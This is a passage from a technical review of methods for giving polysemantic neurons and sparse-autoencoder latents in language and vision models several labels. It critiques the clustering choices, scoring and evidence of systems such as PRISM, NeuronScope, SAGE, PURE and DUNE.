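The polysemanticity score has a related problem, because labels can differ just because they are wrong. Kopf and colleagues compared each unit's score with the similarity of five labels taken at random from other units. In most models, a unit's own labels were clearly more alike than the random ones, but in Llama 3.1 8B they were often nearly as dissimilar.

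Many of the Llama labels probably describe accidental groups of web pages, not separate meanings of a neuron. The five labels for a typical Llama neuron are as unrelated as labels for five different neurons, but the average Llama label has an AUC of 0.52, so the labels barely predict when the neurons are active. Gemma Scope's latents have the most similar labels and so appear the most monosemantic, yet their average AUC is 0.43, so a latent's labels can be similar without being accurate.

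Kopf and colleagues also checked the score against human judgement. Seven students from two institutions, none involved in the project, spent an average of 140 minutes on eight units. For every unit, they read PRISM's five clusters, wrote a label for each and rated the labels' similarity to one another from 0 to 1. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. Two Gemma Scope latents with high PRISM scores received human ratings of 0.90 and 0.80. One of the examples has five labels that all refer to time in different contexts.

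This is reasonable evidence that Gemini and people describe the same clusters in similar ways. But the participants never sorted the excerpts themselves. Anyone given one pile of texts about sport and another about cooking will write two different labels, even if the neuron responds to something both piles share. To test the clusters, the participants would have needed to see the excerpts in random order.

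### Choosing the number of clusters

PRISM divides every unit's excerpts into five clusters, regardless of how many meanings the unit has. Kopf and colleagues defend this as a balance between detail and readability. They argue that using five clusters does no harm when a unit has only one meaning, because its labels will be similar, and the latent for time supports this argument. They also acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters can't guarantee that the labels include all of a unit's concepts, or even the most important ones.

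Rare senses are at particular risk, because k-means favours large groups. Suppose it must divide 1,000 excerpts into two clusters, and a share p of them concern chess. The centre of the chess texts lies at a distance D from the centre of the bread texts. The bread texts themselves form two equal halves, say recipes and restaurant reviews, whose centres are d apart. Giving chess its own cluster reduces the total squared distance by

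1,000 × p(1 − p)D²

and splitting the bread texts reduces it by about

1,000 × (1 − p)d² / 4

k-means therefore separates chess only if D is greater than roughly d / (2√p). For p = 1/51, chess would have to be 3.6 times as far from bread as recipes are from restaurant reviews. For p = 0.1, it would have to be 1.6 times as far. Five clusters give chess more chances, but bread texts may also fall into more than two groups. If chess loses, its texts join a bread cluster, and Gemini sees only the 20 strongest excerpts from that cluster.

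A distance threshold such as Foote's avoids this, because it doesn't depend on how many texts a group contains. One or two unusual examples can stay separate from 98 others, which is how the 50-to-1 neuron was found. But every stray example can also become its own cluster, and the choice of 0.5 determines how finely the program divides a unit. Lee, Kwon and colleagues also object to a preset number of clusters, and their method for image models, *SPICE*, sets the number for each neuron automatically. As another safeguard, researchers working on image models have compared the clusters with those that arise by chance, since k-means will divide even data with no structure into five clusters.

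### Clustering by topic or by what activated the unit

The sentence encoder represents the whole of a 512-token excerpt, about a page of text, although the unit may have responded to only a few words. Suppose a latent is active on the word "office" wherever it occurs. Its excerpts might concern elections, software and films, and an encoder that groups texts by topic would separate them. The latent would then appear to have several senses even though one short label describes it. Conversely, suppose a latent is active on both ingredients and dates. If most recipe blogs contain both, sorting the blogs by topic would not separate the two meanings.

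PRISM's brackets could help the explainer correct this, since they show that "office" is the active word in every cluster. But they mark every token with a positive activation above the excerpt's 90th percentile, which is about 51 tokens per excerpt and 1,000 per cluster for a neuron that is active on much of the text. One of PRISM's labels for a GPT-2 XL neuron lists the health benefits of avocado, tools for testing colours, teriyaki chicken wings and blood parasites in reptiles. A label for a GPT-2 Small latent combines IBM and cystic fibrosis. In such cases the clustering has evidently failed to produce groups with a common theme, and Gemini has written lists despite its instructions.

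For a rare latent, the top 1% of excerpts can include some that don't activate it at all. If a latent were active on one token in 100,000, only about 0.5% of excerpts would contain any activation, so half of the top 1% would contain none. Kopf and colleagues found that activations within the top 1% were rarely extremely small relative to the highest, so this probably affects a minority of units. They also caution that relying on strongly activating texts from one corpus can miss rare patterns.

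*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which uses words with several meanings, such as "bank" in the earlier example, suggests how often word forms could mislead a program that compares meanings. Among neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs contained the same word form and did not reflect a genuinely different concept. The share would presumably be lower in ordinary text, where fewer pairs involve an ambiguous word. One GPT-2 latent responded about equally to the different meanings of 232 such words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". An encoder that groups texts by topic would probably find many senses in this latent.

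These problems are a reason to compare examples by what happened inside the model. Foote argues that an outside encoder may impose structure that the model's computation doesn't use, whereas a neuron embedding contains only numbers that the neuron uses. The embedding would give little weight to a text's topic unless that topic affected the neuron.

Neuron embeddings also have weaknesses. They use only the token with the highest activation, although Foote suggests combining several. Foote also notes that they can't detect features that appear only across several neurons together. And they depend on how the model arranges its information. Rotating h and w together would leave the neuron's activation the same but change the individual products, which could change the clusters. In the example with bread and chess, each entry of h had a single meaning, which may not be true in real models.

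A more thorough version of the internal approach traces which earlier parts of the model produced each activation, then groups examples by those sources. *Circuit Insights* (2025) found this helpful for polysemantic units in language models, but less so in layer 0, where there is almost nothing earlier to trace. Units in that layer averaged 1.05 clusters each. The paper also warns that the wrong settings can split a unit into too many clusters.

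Neither Foote nor Kopf and colleagues tested whether clustering examples by the model's internal representations or by those of an outside encoder produces better labels. An experiment could test this by replacing PRISM's sentence encoder with neuron embeddings while keeping its excerpts, explainer and number of clusters the same. *NeuronScope* avoids choosing a representation for the examples by having a model explain them first and then clustering the pieces of the explanation.

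## Language-model experiments: splitting one label into several

Some methods have a language model describe every pattern it finds in a unit's examples, then split that description into separate labels, instead of sorting the examples themselves. The labels therefore depend on the description, which may not match what the unit does.

### One label for each sign

The simplest way to give a neuron two labels is to write one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the research lab Transluce. In this model, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. They collected the most positive and the most negative examples separately and labelled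 each set. One neuron is strongly negative in texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest, and strongly positive in texts that mention the eastern Sierra or the East Coast. A label written only from the positive examples would have missed the Pacific Northwest texts.

Splitting activations by sign is reliable because a number's sign is unambiguous, but it can't separate two meanings with the same sign. If bread-making and chess both produce positive activations, they have to share a label. For each sign, Choi and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring of 25 candidate labels. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible, so the label may omit a sense.

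### How NeuronScope works

*NeuronScope* aims for one label per meaning, however many meanings there are:

1. Collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, from chatbot conversations and web pages. GPT-4o reads them and writes broad draft explanations that keep every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits the drafts into complete sentences, each of which states a single condition for the neuron to activate.
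3. An embedding model converts the sentences into vectors, and a program called HDBSCAN looks for places where the vectors are densely packed. It works out the number of clusters from the data and sets isolated points aside as noise. A cluster needs at least two sentences, and the sentence nearest its centre becomes its starting label.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each starting label over as many as five rounds, with eight candidates per round. A version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to act as a simulator, predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the candidate with the highest correlation wins.

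Splitting can keep a minor meaning that a one-sentence summary might drop. If a draft says "mostly bread-making, with some chess notation", step 2 turns it into two sentences that give both topics equal weight.

However, a meaning that appears in none of the drafts cannot be recovered, because no step after step 1 works from the texts. Even the prompt for rewriting contains only earlier labels and their scores. For example, drafts that mention only bread could still produce separate labels for dough, ovens and recipes. The neuron would then appear to have three meanings, but the labels would still omit its second real meaning.

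A meaning that the drafts mention only once can also be lost, since a single sentence can't form a cluster. Suppose GPT-4o writes three drafts, each from a separate random sample of 20 examples, and includes exactly one sentence about chess whenever it sees a chess text. If bread is 50 times as common as chess, at least one draft mentions chess 70% of the time, but two or more do so only 25% of the time. Keeping the isolated sentences would avoid this loss but produce many stray labels.

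The feed-forward neurons of all three models in the study can have strongly negative activations, but *NeuronScope* describes collecting only texts with large activations. For a neuron like the West Coast and East Coast one, this method would presumably miss one of the two meanings.

### How many meanings it finds

The study covers four layers in each model and the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. The ranges below are across layers.

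| Model | Labels per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

These are not estimates for a typical neuron. In Llama, 200 neurons are 1.4% of a layer, and the most frequently active neurons may well respond to more things than the rest.

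The counts also depend on the clustering. By default, the standard HDBSCAN software either finds at least two clusters or treats every point as noise. *NeuronScope* mentions no setting other than the minimum cluster size. If the rest were left at their defaults, a neuron with one meaning could not get a count of one unless the researchers handled such cases separately. The averages for Gemma and Qwen would then be barely above two, the fewest clusters HDBSCAN can find. Llama's higher count might reflect a real difference between the models, but longer or more numerous drafts would also raise it, because they give HDBSCAN more sentences to group.

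Distinct clusters of sentences aren't necessarily distinct meanings either. *NeuronScope* plots three well-separated clusters for neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama and presents them as evidence of several coexisting meanings. The clusters concern familiar words with altered spelling, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants, but the single label "oddly spelled words" would cover all three.

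### Six labels for neuron 8893

The paper works through every stage for neuron 8893, also in layer 5 of Llama. GPT-4o wrote three drafts: one about calculation and words such as "Compute", one about the beginnings of lines of code and comments, and one about incomplete or faulty code. The six final labels concern:

1. isolated symbols such as "#", and double curly brackets that are empty or oddly placed
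2. the plus sign, especially where the version-control system Git uses it to mark added lines
3. the "#" that begins a comment in Python
4. code with errors in it
5. unfinished fragments of code
6. the first character of a line that begins a comment

Several of these labels describe the same thing in different words. When a Python comment is on its own line, labels 3 and 6 pick out the same character, which label 1 also includes. Git's plus sign also comes at the start of a line. Labels 4 and 5 both match the third draft, where the inference that code was faulty or incomplete rested partly on "#" symbols and the odd brackets.

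The brackets are almost certainly a mistake. The explainer is told that delimiters surround the active tokens, and in drafts for another neuron, active words appear in double curly brackets, the format Choi and colleagues used. An empty pair probably marks a space or a line break. GPT-4o seems to have treated the highlighting as part of the code, and five rounds of rewriting did not remove the error.

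The label "the start of a line of code or a comment" would cover most of the list, so the neuron probably has one to three senses rather than six. Calculation, the only drafted meaning with no obvious connection to the layout of code, is missing from the final labels, even though two of the split sentences were about it. It may not be a separate sense, since comments in code often begin with words like "Compute". The paper prints 16 split sentences, but they include only one of the six starting labels word for word. The printed list must therefore be incomplete, and readers cannot trace where calculation was dropped.

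Testing the neuron on new texts could settle most of this. For example, if it is active on a plus sign in the middle of a sum, then label 2 describes something more than the start of a line. The researchers didn't run such tests.

The comparison with single labels has the same problem. For five Llama neurons, *NeuronScope* prints its own labels beside one written by the method of Choi and colleagues. The single label for neuron 12085 describes US towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater, often in connection with a university. NeuronScope gives three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any town anywhere. Each label covers everything the previous one does, so they can't be three unrelated meanings. For neuron 12241, the single label includes "series", "combo" and "succession". NeuronScope gives "combo" and "succession" separate labels, and narrows "combo"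 to a pairing of two items from a computer game. The other three neurons also get three closely related labels each, and the paper gives no scores with any of the comparisons.

### What the gains in score show

Rewriting raised the scores by about 0.05 in Llama, 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma and 0.10 in Qwen. The baseline skipped the rewriting step but was otherwise the same system, with as many labels per neuron. The gains are therefore evidence that rewriting helps, but not about whether several labels are better than one.

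Some of the gain is probably luck, because step 4 keeps the best of up to 40 candidates. *NeuronScope* doesn't mention a final test on separate texts. Choi and colleagues ran such a test for 100 neurons. The labels they had picked as the best of 25 often scored slightly worse on the fresh texts, and the two scores differed by 0.04 on average. A bias of that size would account for most of the gain in Llama and less than half of the gain in Qwen.

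It is also unclear whether the feedback improves the scores. Choi and colleagues found that, even without feedback, the best score keeps rising as the explainer writes more candidates, with diminishing gains. A fair control would have drawn 40 independent candidates for each cluster and kept the best.

It is unclear which texts each label has to predict. The formal statement of the method scores a label on the texts that belong to its own meaning, but the clusters contain sentences, no step assigns texts to them, and the appendix defines the score over a whole held-out set. Taken literally, the appendix's definition requires every label to account for everything the neuron does, which would give a low score to a correct label for a minor sense. By the earlier formula, a perfect label for a sense that makes up a tenth of a rarely active neuron's activations has a correlation of about 0.32.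 Rewriting could raise that label's score by moving it towards the dominant sense.

Judging by the scores, a neuron's labels may overlap. If K labels name K separate senses and are all scored on the same texts, their average correlation can't exceed about 1/√K, even with a perfect simulator. In layer 5 of Llama, neurons have 5.05 labels on average, which puts the limit at about 0.45, or slightly higher because the number of labels varies between neurons. The rewritten labels score 0.51, with a simulator that is surely far from perfect. Many of the labels must therefore describe the same activations, unless the researchers scored each label on its own texts or reported something other than the average over a neuron's labels. The paper leaves both possibilities open.

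### Testing each explanation on new texts

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system with the same senior author, does test its explanations. It works on latents, which may also need several labels. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the latents with the largest share of activity were systematically less interpretable than others.

In SAGE, GPT-5 reads ten texts that strongly activate a latent and proposes several explanations, four in the main setup. For each explanation, it writes a short text that should activate the latent, and the system measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it or tries another text. Finally, it merges the accepted explanations into one description, which can have several parts.

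Han and colleagues compared these descriptions with Neuronpedia's on 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same examples. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a description that activate the latent at least half as strongly as the strongest original example. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.30 with Neuronpedia's descriptions and 0.59 with the new ones. The correlation between predicted and real activations improved much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

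Neither improvement shows that SAGE found more meanings. As with MAD, a label can get a higher generative accuracy by omitting a meaning. For the earlier latent that activates at 10 on bread and 4 on chess, every sentence about chess falls below the threshold, so "bread-making" can score 1 while "bread-making or chess notation" scores about 0.5. Much of the gain probably comes from describing a single meaning more precisely. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one latent covered negative contractions in general, but SAGE found that the latent responded to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't".

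SAGE's main example of a latent with several meanings is also of this kind. Its description says that it responds to locks in computer code, such as Python's RLock, and not to the word "lock" in ordinary English. The second half only states an exclusion, so the latent has one sense. The appendix has a better example, a unit in Qwen3 4B that responds to "amnesty" and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". According to the description, the unit does not respond to "Amsterdam" or "hamster", so shared letters alone may not explain the last three. Knowing which similar words fail to activate a unit is an advantage over splitting a draft.

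Han and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 latents had more than one accepted meaning. Raising the number of starting explanations from five to 15 improved the correlation only from 0.648 to 0.667. Perhaps few latents had further meanings, or ten examples contained too little evidence of them.

### Later systems

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes an agent that also tests competing explanations but doesn't always merge them. If at least two clearly different explanations score well enough and none beats another on every measure, the agent flags the latent as polysemantic and reports them all. The paper's example is a latent in layer 4 of Gemma 2, with "coding snippets and equations" ranked first and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" second.

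The evidence for the second meaning is weak. Texts about code and equations activated the latent 13 standard deviations more than their controls did. For the medical texts the difference was about one standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.064, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent ranks explanations by their average position on seven measures. Several of these depend on a language model's reading of the texts, so an explanation can rank high even if its texts don't activate the latent much.

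*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same senior author as SAGE and NeuronScope, went back to one label per latent. It trained a model to write labels directly from a latent's stored direction. During training, another model writes several texts from each candidate label, and the candidate's reward is the highest activation among those texts. The resulting labels activated their latents more reliably than Neuronpedia's in all six layers tested. But for the latent that activates at 10 on bread and 4 on chess, "bread-making" and "bread-making or chess notation" both get a reward of about 10, so training does not favor the label that mentions chess.

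## Vision-model experiments: separating meanings by image or by computation

Most research on neurons with several meanings in vision models tries to separate the meanings before labelling them. Researchers divide the images that activate a neuron into groups, hoping each group has one meaning that a person or a model can describe. Some group the images by content, others by which earlier neurons caused the activation.

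### Grouping images by the layer's activity

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations With Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the images that most strongly activate a neuron and recorded the activations of all 2,048 neurons in its layer for each image. They clustered these sets of activations, discarded outliers and turned each cluster into a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activity that represents one meaning. One neuron responds to both apples and sports scenes. Its two concept vectors share a large entry for that neuron but differ in some of their other large entries, so other neurons in the layer help distinguish the two meanings. A neuron that responds to peacocks and vans also got two vectors, while one that responds to dark backgrounds got a single vector.

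This method produces directions without verbal labels. In a user study, participants wrote labels for the concepts or judged suggested ones. One participant rejected "curvy" and proposed "sinusoidal".

A weakness of this approach is that the layer's activity reflects everything in a picture. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The images that activate it can look dissimilar by this measure just because one contains an aeroplane and another a boat. When many of the images that activate a neuron most strongly belong to one class, such as custard apples, the clustering may just separate that class from everything else.

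### Grouping images by their route through the network

Dreyer and colleagues instead group images by how the activation came about. For neuron k, they give each neuron i in the previous layer a contribution score:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the earlier neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how much a small increase in Aᵢ would raise neuron k's activation. For an active neuron that adds up weighted inputs, the score is input times weight, as in Foote's neuron embeddings, so an aeroplane that does not affect neuron k contributes nothing to the score.

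They computed these scores for the 100 strongest images of each neuron in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers. They then used k-means to form two clusters per neuron. Each cluster defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image is assigned to the closer cluster. The method doesn't change the network. It separated lipstick from boars in one neuron, and printed letters from orcas in another.

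To test the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron. They converted the crops into vectors with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compared distances within and between clusters. PURE separated the crops better than clustering by the layer's activity did, in all three networks and with two to five clusters. In the largest network, it did almost as well as clustering the crops by appearance with another vision model, DINOv2. This is impressive because clusters of visually similar crops score well on this test, and PURE does not use the crops. But PURE doesn't produce labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether cleaner groups lead to better labels.

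### When route and meaning differ

PURE assumes that each meaning reaches a neuron through its own set of earlier neurons. This can fail in both directions.

A network can detect the same thing through different computations, so clustering by computation could separate activations that share one meaning. For example, it could split one of the InceptionV1 neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way, although "dog heads" describes it completely.

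PURE traces contributions back only one layer, so it cannot separate meanings that the network combined earlier. For example, if a neuron got most of its input from an earlier neuron that already responds to both cats and cars, images of cats and cars would have nearly the same contribution scores. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering on full circuits as future work.

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, found that language models can use different mechanisms for similar meanings and similar mechanisms for different meanings. They studied how a model continues a text, not what a single unit responds to, so their results don't show how often these mismatches occur in neurons.

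In some cases, the computation behind a neuron's response is a better guide to its meaning than the appearance of the images. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to dog ears and toy windmills, apparently because both contain triangles. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, which would suggest the label "dogs or toy windmills". If the neuron detects triangles, that label is wrong, and so is any test that rewards CLIP's grouping. Showing the neuron triangular road signs would settle whether it detects triangles, much as images of ferrets settled the question for the supposed sleekness neuron.

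### Splitting the neuron itself

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, make the same assumption about routes but use the clusters to change the network:

1. Find the places in a large set of images where a neuron is most active, 400,000 of them in the main experiment.
2. At each place, multiply the neuron's inputs by their weights and scale the resulting list to length 1. Cluster the lists with HDBSCAN, the program that *NeuronScope* applies to sentences.
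3. Replace the neuron with one subunit per cluster. If an input matters clearly more to some clusters than to the rest, divide its weight among those clusters' subunits. Otherwise, divide it equally among all of them.
4. Add up the subunits' values.

For example, an input that matters only for pictures of the ocean keeps its full weight in the ocean subunit and has a weight of zero in the others. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits' values add up to the neuron's original value. Processing one layer of 768 neurons took 26 to 30 hours on a single GPU.

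The main experiment used the last layer of DINOv2, a Transformer. Coherence is how similar the images that most activate a unit are to each other in DINOv2's own representation. The last column is the correlation between a unit's real activations and those predicted from its best-fitting single concept.

| Units | Classification accuracy | Coherence | Correlation, one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 84.3% | 36.2 | 0.10 |
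| Neurons split at random | – | 35.7 | 0.13 |
| DUNE | 84.3% | 64.9 | 0.34 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 82.9% | 56.9 | 0.32 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 81.3% | 51.6 | 0.33 |

Any division of the weights that adds up to the originals would preserve accuracy, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence about meaning. The random split, however, shows that DUNE's higher coherence and correlation do not come merely from having more units.

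The correlation matters most for labelling, because it resembles a simulation score for a label that names one concept. DUNE more than triples it, to 0.34, but that explains only about 12% of the variance. The test also allows only one concept per unit, which puts a neuron with several senses at a disadvantage. Bağcı and colleagues did not try predicting the original neuron from a list of its subunits' concepts, which might have worked just as well.

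The improvement also depends on the network. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional model, DUNE raised coherence from 9.9 to 32.7 but the correlation only from 0.182 to 0.185. The images with the strongest activations became more alike, but a single concept predicted the activations hardly any better.

Bağcı and colleagues tested whether the subunits affect behaviour separately by steering a model that writes image captions. They switched off the subunits that contributed most to recognising a chosen object, such as a cake. At one setting, this removed the object from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects. With the original neurons, the best setting removed the object from 55% of captions but kept only 41% of the other objects. This is good evidence that the split separates some concepts inside the model, not just in the pictures.

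### Choosing the number of senses

Dreyer and colleagues mostly set the number of clusters to two, just as Kopf and colleagues set it to five for text. One of five randomly chosen ResNet-50 neurons appeared to have three meanings, which two clusters could not separate properly.

O'Mahony and colleagues instead set a minimum distance and merged clusters until none were closer than that. For the neuron that responds to apples and sports, any distance from about 16 to 28 gives two clusters, while 15 gives three. Another neuron has two clusters between about 14 and 17, and one cluster above that range. The apples-and-sports split is more convincing because it holds over a wider range of distances.

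DUNE does not preset the number of subunits, but its results depend heavily on two other settings. In the same layer of DINOv2, it found an average of four subunits per neuron from 60,000 places and eight from 400,000. Reducing the smallest permitted cluster from 1,000 places to 750 raised the average to 11. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the sizes of the autoencoders in their comparisons, so the averages are not counts of meanings.

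The share of neurons that seem polysemantic also depends on the method. With 60,000 places, DUNE split 673 of the 768 neurons. In ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found that clustering helped substantially for only a few hundred of 2,048 neurons, though they judged three of their five random examples polysemantic by eye. The two studies used different networks as well as different criteria.

DUNE's scores kept improving with more splitting, so they can't be used to decide where to stop. As the average number of subunits rose from four to eight to 11, coherence rose from 62.7 to 64.9 to 66.8, and the correlation from 0.29 to 0.34 to 0.36. Choosing the number automatically had no clear advantage either. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN, which does this, with k-means at the same overall size, coherence fell to 52.7 but the correlation rose slightly, to 0.36.

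Using more examples helps with rare senses. With 400,000 places, a sense needs only 0.25% of them to form a cluster of 1,000. A sense 50 times rarer than the dominant one, if it activated the neuron equally strongly, would account for about 7,800 of those places but only about two of PURE's 100 images.

Lee and colleagues designed SPICE to compare convolutional networks with Transformers, so it avoids tracing rules that work for only one architecture. SPICE also sets its own number of clusters, and it outputs a set of concept clusters for each neuron. They describe their work as the first systematic comparison of polysemanticity across the two architectures, and also examine how polysemanticity varies with depth and forms through different pathways. DUNE's results suggest checking that any difference between architectures persists when the clustering settings change, since those settings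 alone can nearly triple the count within one layer.

### Comparing the clusters with chance

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, compare a neuron's clusters with what chance would produce. They take the 50 image patches that activate a ResNet-50 neuron most, convert them into vectors with CLIP and form two to five clusters, whichever number separates them best. They then compute three scores:

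- S measures how well separated the clusters are.
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the images' class labels.
- D measures how clearly each cluster matches one phrase from a list of 1,602, using the gap between its best and second-best matches.

They compare each score with 20 randomised versions and convert the result to a scale on which 0.5 is chance. The index is the product of the three results and does not include a written label. Most neurons with a high index had two or three clusters, and neurons in the last stage of the network scored higher than those in the stage before.

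In the last stage, a randomly chosen real neuron had a higher index than a randomised one 98.7% of the time, though the paper also gives this figure as 0.599 in one place, probably by mistake. The comparison for S is seriously flawed because Gupta and Kumar randomise the vectors by rotating them all together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The clusters should be just as well separated after the rotation, so S should be at chance for every neuron. Yet S alone reportedly distinguished real neurons from randomised ones perfectly, so something other than cluster structure must have caused the difference. Arbitrary directions in the layer, like those Bolukbasi and colleagues used for BERT, would be a better baseline.

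Q and D have more sensible baselines, because shuffling the cluster assignments destroys the clusters' match with classes. But a neuron can score well on either without having unrelated meanings. A neuron that responds to two breeds of dog could have clusters that closely match two classes. D does not compare the clusters with one another, so both could match "dog" and still score well.

The index is also unstable for individual neurons. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42, and D scores from two versions of the text encoder correlated at only 0.21.

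Gupta and Kumar then tested ten high-scoring neurons by pasting new patches into images at the point of strongest activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. Patches from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Pasting a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image left the activation at the original point almost unchanged.

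They interpret this as evidence that the clusters are real features that activate the neuron. The drop for the other cluster is puzzling, because a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars should still activate when a strongly activating car patch replaces a dog. Perhaps the car patch worked only in its original surroundings, in which case the experiment partly measured how well the patches fitted the image. Pasting patches from both clusters onto the same plain background would test more clearly whether each is enough on its own to activate the neuron.

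### Putting the concepts into words

In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues generate text descriptions of channels, each of which is a neuron applied at every position in an image. For each channel, GPT-4o is shown 15 strongly activating patches and describes each one with three short terms, looking for features that the patches share. Another model then removes terms that duplicate the meaning of others. One ResNet-152 channel received "shark", "blue" and "water" for eight patches, "keypad", "buttons" and "numbers" for two, and burger ingredients for another. The number of terms per channel is not fixed in advance and averaged 13.

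From these terms, Yu and colleagues calculate an entropy score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the terms occur about equally often. If pᵢ is the share of term i and n is the number of terms, the score is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

The formula pads any list of fewer than 15 terms with extra entries. The shark channel scored 0.81.

GPT-4o often uses several terms for a single meaning, which affects the score. If a channel responds only to sharks in blue water and GPT-4o gives the same three terms for every patch, the score is 0.70. If eight patches show sharks and seven show keypads, again with three fixed terms each, the score rises to 0.85, as it should. But a channel that responds only to sharks also scores 0.85 if GPT-4o writes "shark" and two details that differ from patch to patch. The score therefore cannot distinguish two unrelated meanings from one meaning in varied pictures. In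 a test with 300 pairs of channels, it matched people's judgments of which channel was more polysemantic 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The terms then go into written explanations of the network's decisions. For each image, a language model reads a caption and picks, for every important channel, the term that best fits the scene. Another model combines these terms into an explanation. GPT-4o rated the explanations for 500 images and people rated those for 100, both on a scale with a maximum of 6.

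| Explanation | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Older hand-written descriptions | 3.14 | 2.62 |
| CoE without choosing terms to fit the image | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| Full CoE | 5.06 | 5.04 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing a term to fit the image. This is a sensible way to use several labels, because a reader trying to understand one decision needs only the sense that applies to it. However, the model chooses the term from the caption, not from what activated the channel. For a picture of the sea, it could pick "water" for the shark channel even if the channel had responded to something else. The raters judged how good the explanations seemed, so a plausible but wrong term could easily earn a high rating.

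### Which methods have reached language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, and had a larger Gemma model write the labels. In layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, they compared the original neurons with the subunits, about 26 per neuron. The score for how well a label predicted activity on new texts was 62.1 for neurons and 75.9 for subunits, compared with 80.7 for the best autoencoder. The simulation score rose from 1.5 for neurons to 8.3 for subunits, the highest of any method but still very low if, as seems likely, 100 is perfect.

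In another test, which used no labels, a language model read four texts that activate a unit and one that does not, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20.3% of the time for neurons and 20.8% for subunits, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. When Bağcı and colleagues counted only activations above 75% of a subunit's maximum as active, the success rate for subunits rose to 38.3%. Subunits seem to have recognisable meanings mainly when they are strongly active.

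They also show labels for three neurons beside labels for some of those neurons' subunits. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a neuron's single label and labels for its parts.

| Neuron | Subject of the single label | Label's score | Subjects of some subunit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | software development and troubleshooting | 0.64 | fonts in web design, the Middle East, biological processes |
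| 331 | chemical processes and production | 0.79 | software errors, musicians and albums, cell types |
| 543 | mathematical limits and infinity | 0.93 | mathematical notation, sports statistics, copyright notices |

An incomplete label can score well. The label for neuron 543 scored 0.93 but fits only one of the three texts printed as activating the neuron. That text contains a mathematical limit, while the others mention a chicken-and-waffles restaurant and a no-fly list. The subunit labels are less conclusive, because subunits can have negative values that cancel one another. A text about sport may therefore strongly activate one subunit without activating the whole neuron. Only six of the neuron's 24 subunits have published labels, and a full list would be hard to read.

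DUNE, Foote's neuron embeddings and *Circuit Insights* apply grouping by computation to language models. The experiments with concept vectors, PURE, SPICE and CoE all used image models. Gupta and Kumar expect their index to extend to language models but did not test it on one. A text version of their patch experiment would replace the phrase that activates a neuron with a phrase from another cluster, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. CoE's selection step could also be adapted to text by showing readers only the label that fits the passage, provided that the choice depended on what had activated the unit.

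## Scoring all the meanings together

Suppose a unit has three senses, A, B and C, which cause 70%, 20% and 10% of its activations. One method labels it A, a second labels it A and B, and a third gives it five paraphrases of A. Assume that every text that fits a label activates the unit, and that no text contains two senses.

These labels all have a precision of 1, so the best and mean precision are 1 for all three methods. But together the labels cover 70% of the activations for A alone, 90% for A and B, and 70% for the paraphrases. The best recall is also the same for all three, at 70%. The mean recall is 70% for A alone, 45% for A and B, and 70% for the paraphrases, so it ranks the most complete set last. PRISM reports the best and mean of separate scores and NeuronScope rewrites its labels one at a time, so neither shows how much of a unit's activity its labels explain together.

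To score the labels as a set, let N be the number of activating texts, nᵢ the number of those that fit label i, and n the number that fit at least one label. Then

coverage = n / N

redundancy = 1 − n / Σnᵢ

Redundancy is the share of matches that fall on texts another label has already matched. Of 100 activating texts, the five paraphrases all match the same 70, so 280 of their 350 matches are repeats and their redundancy is 80%.

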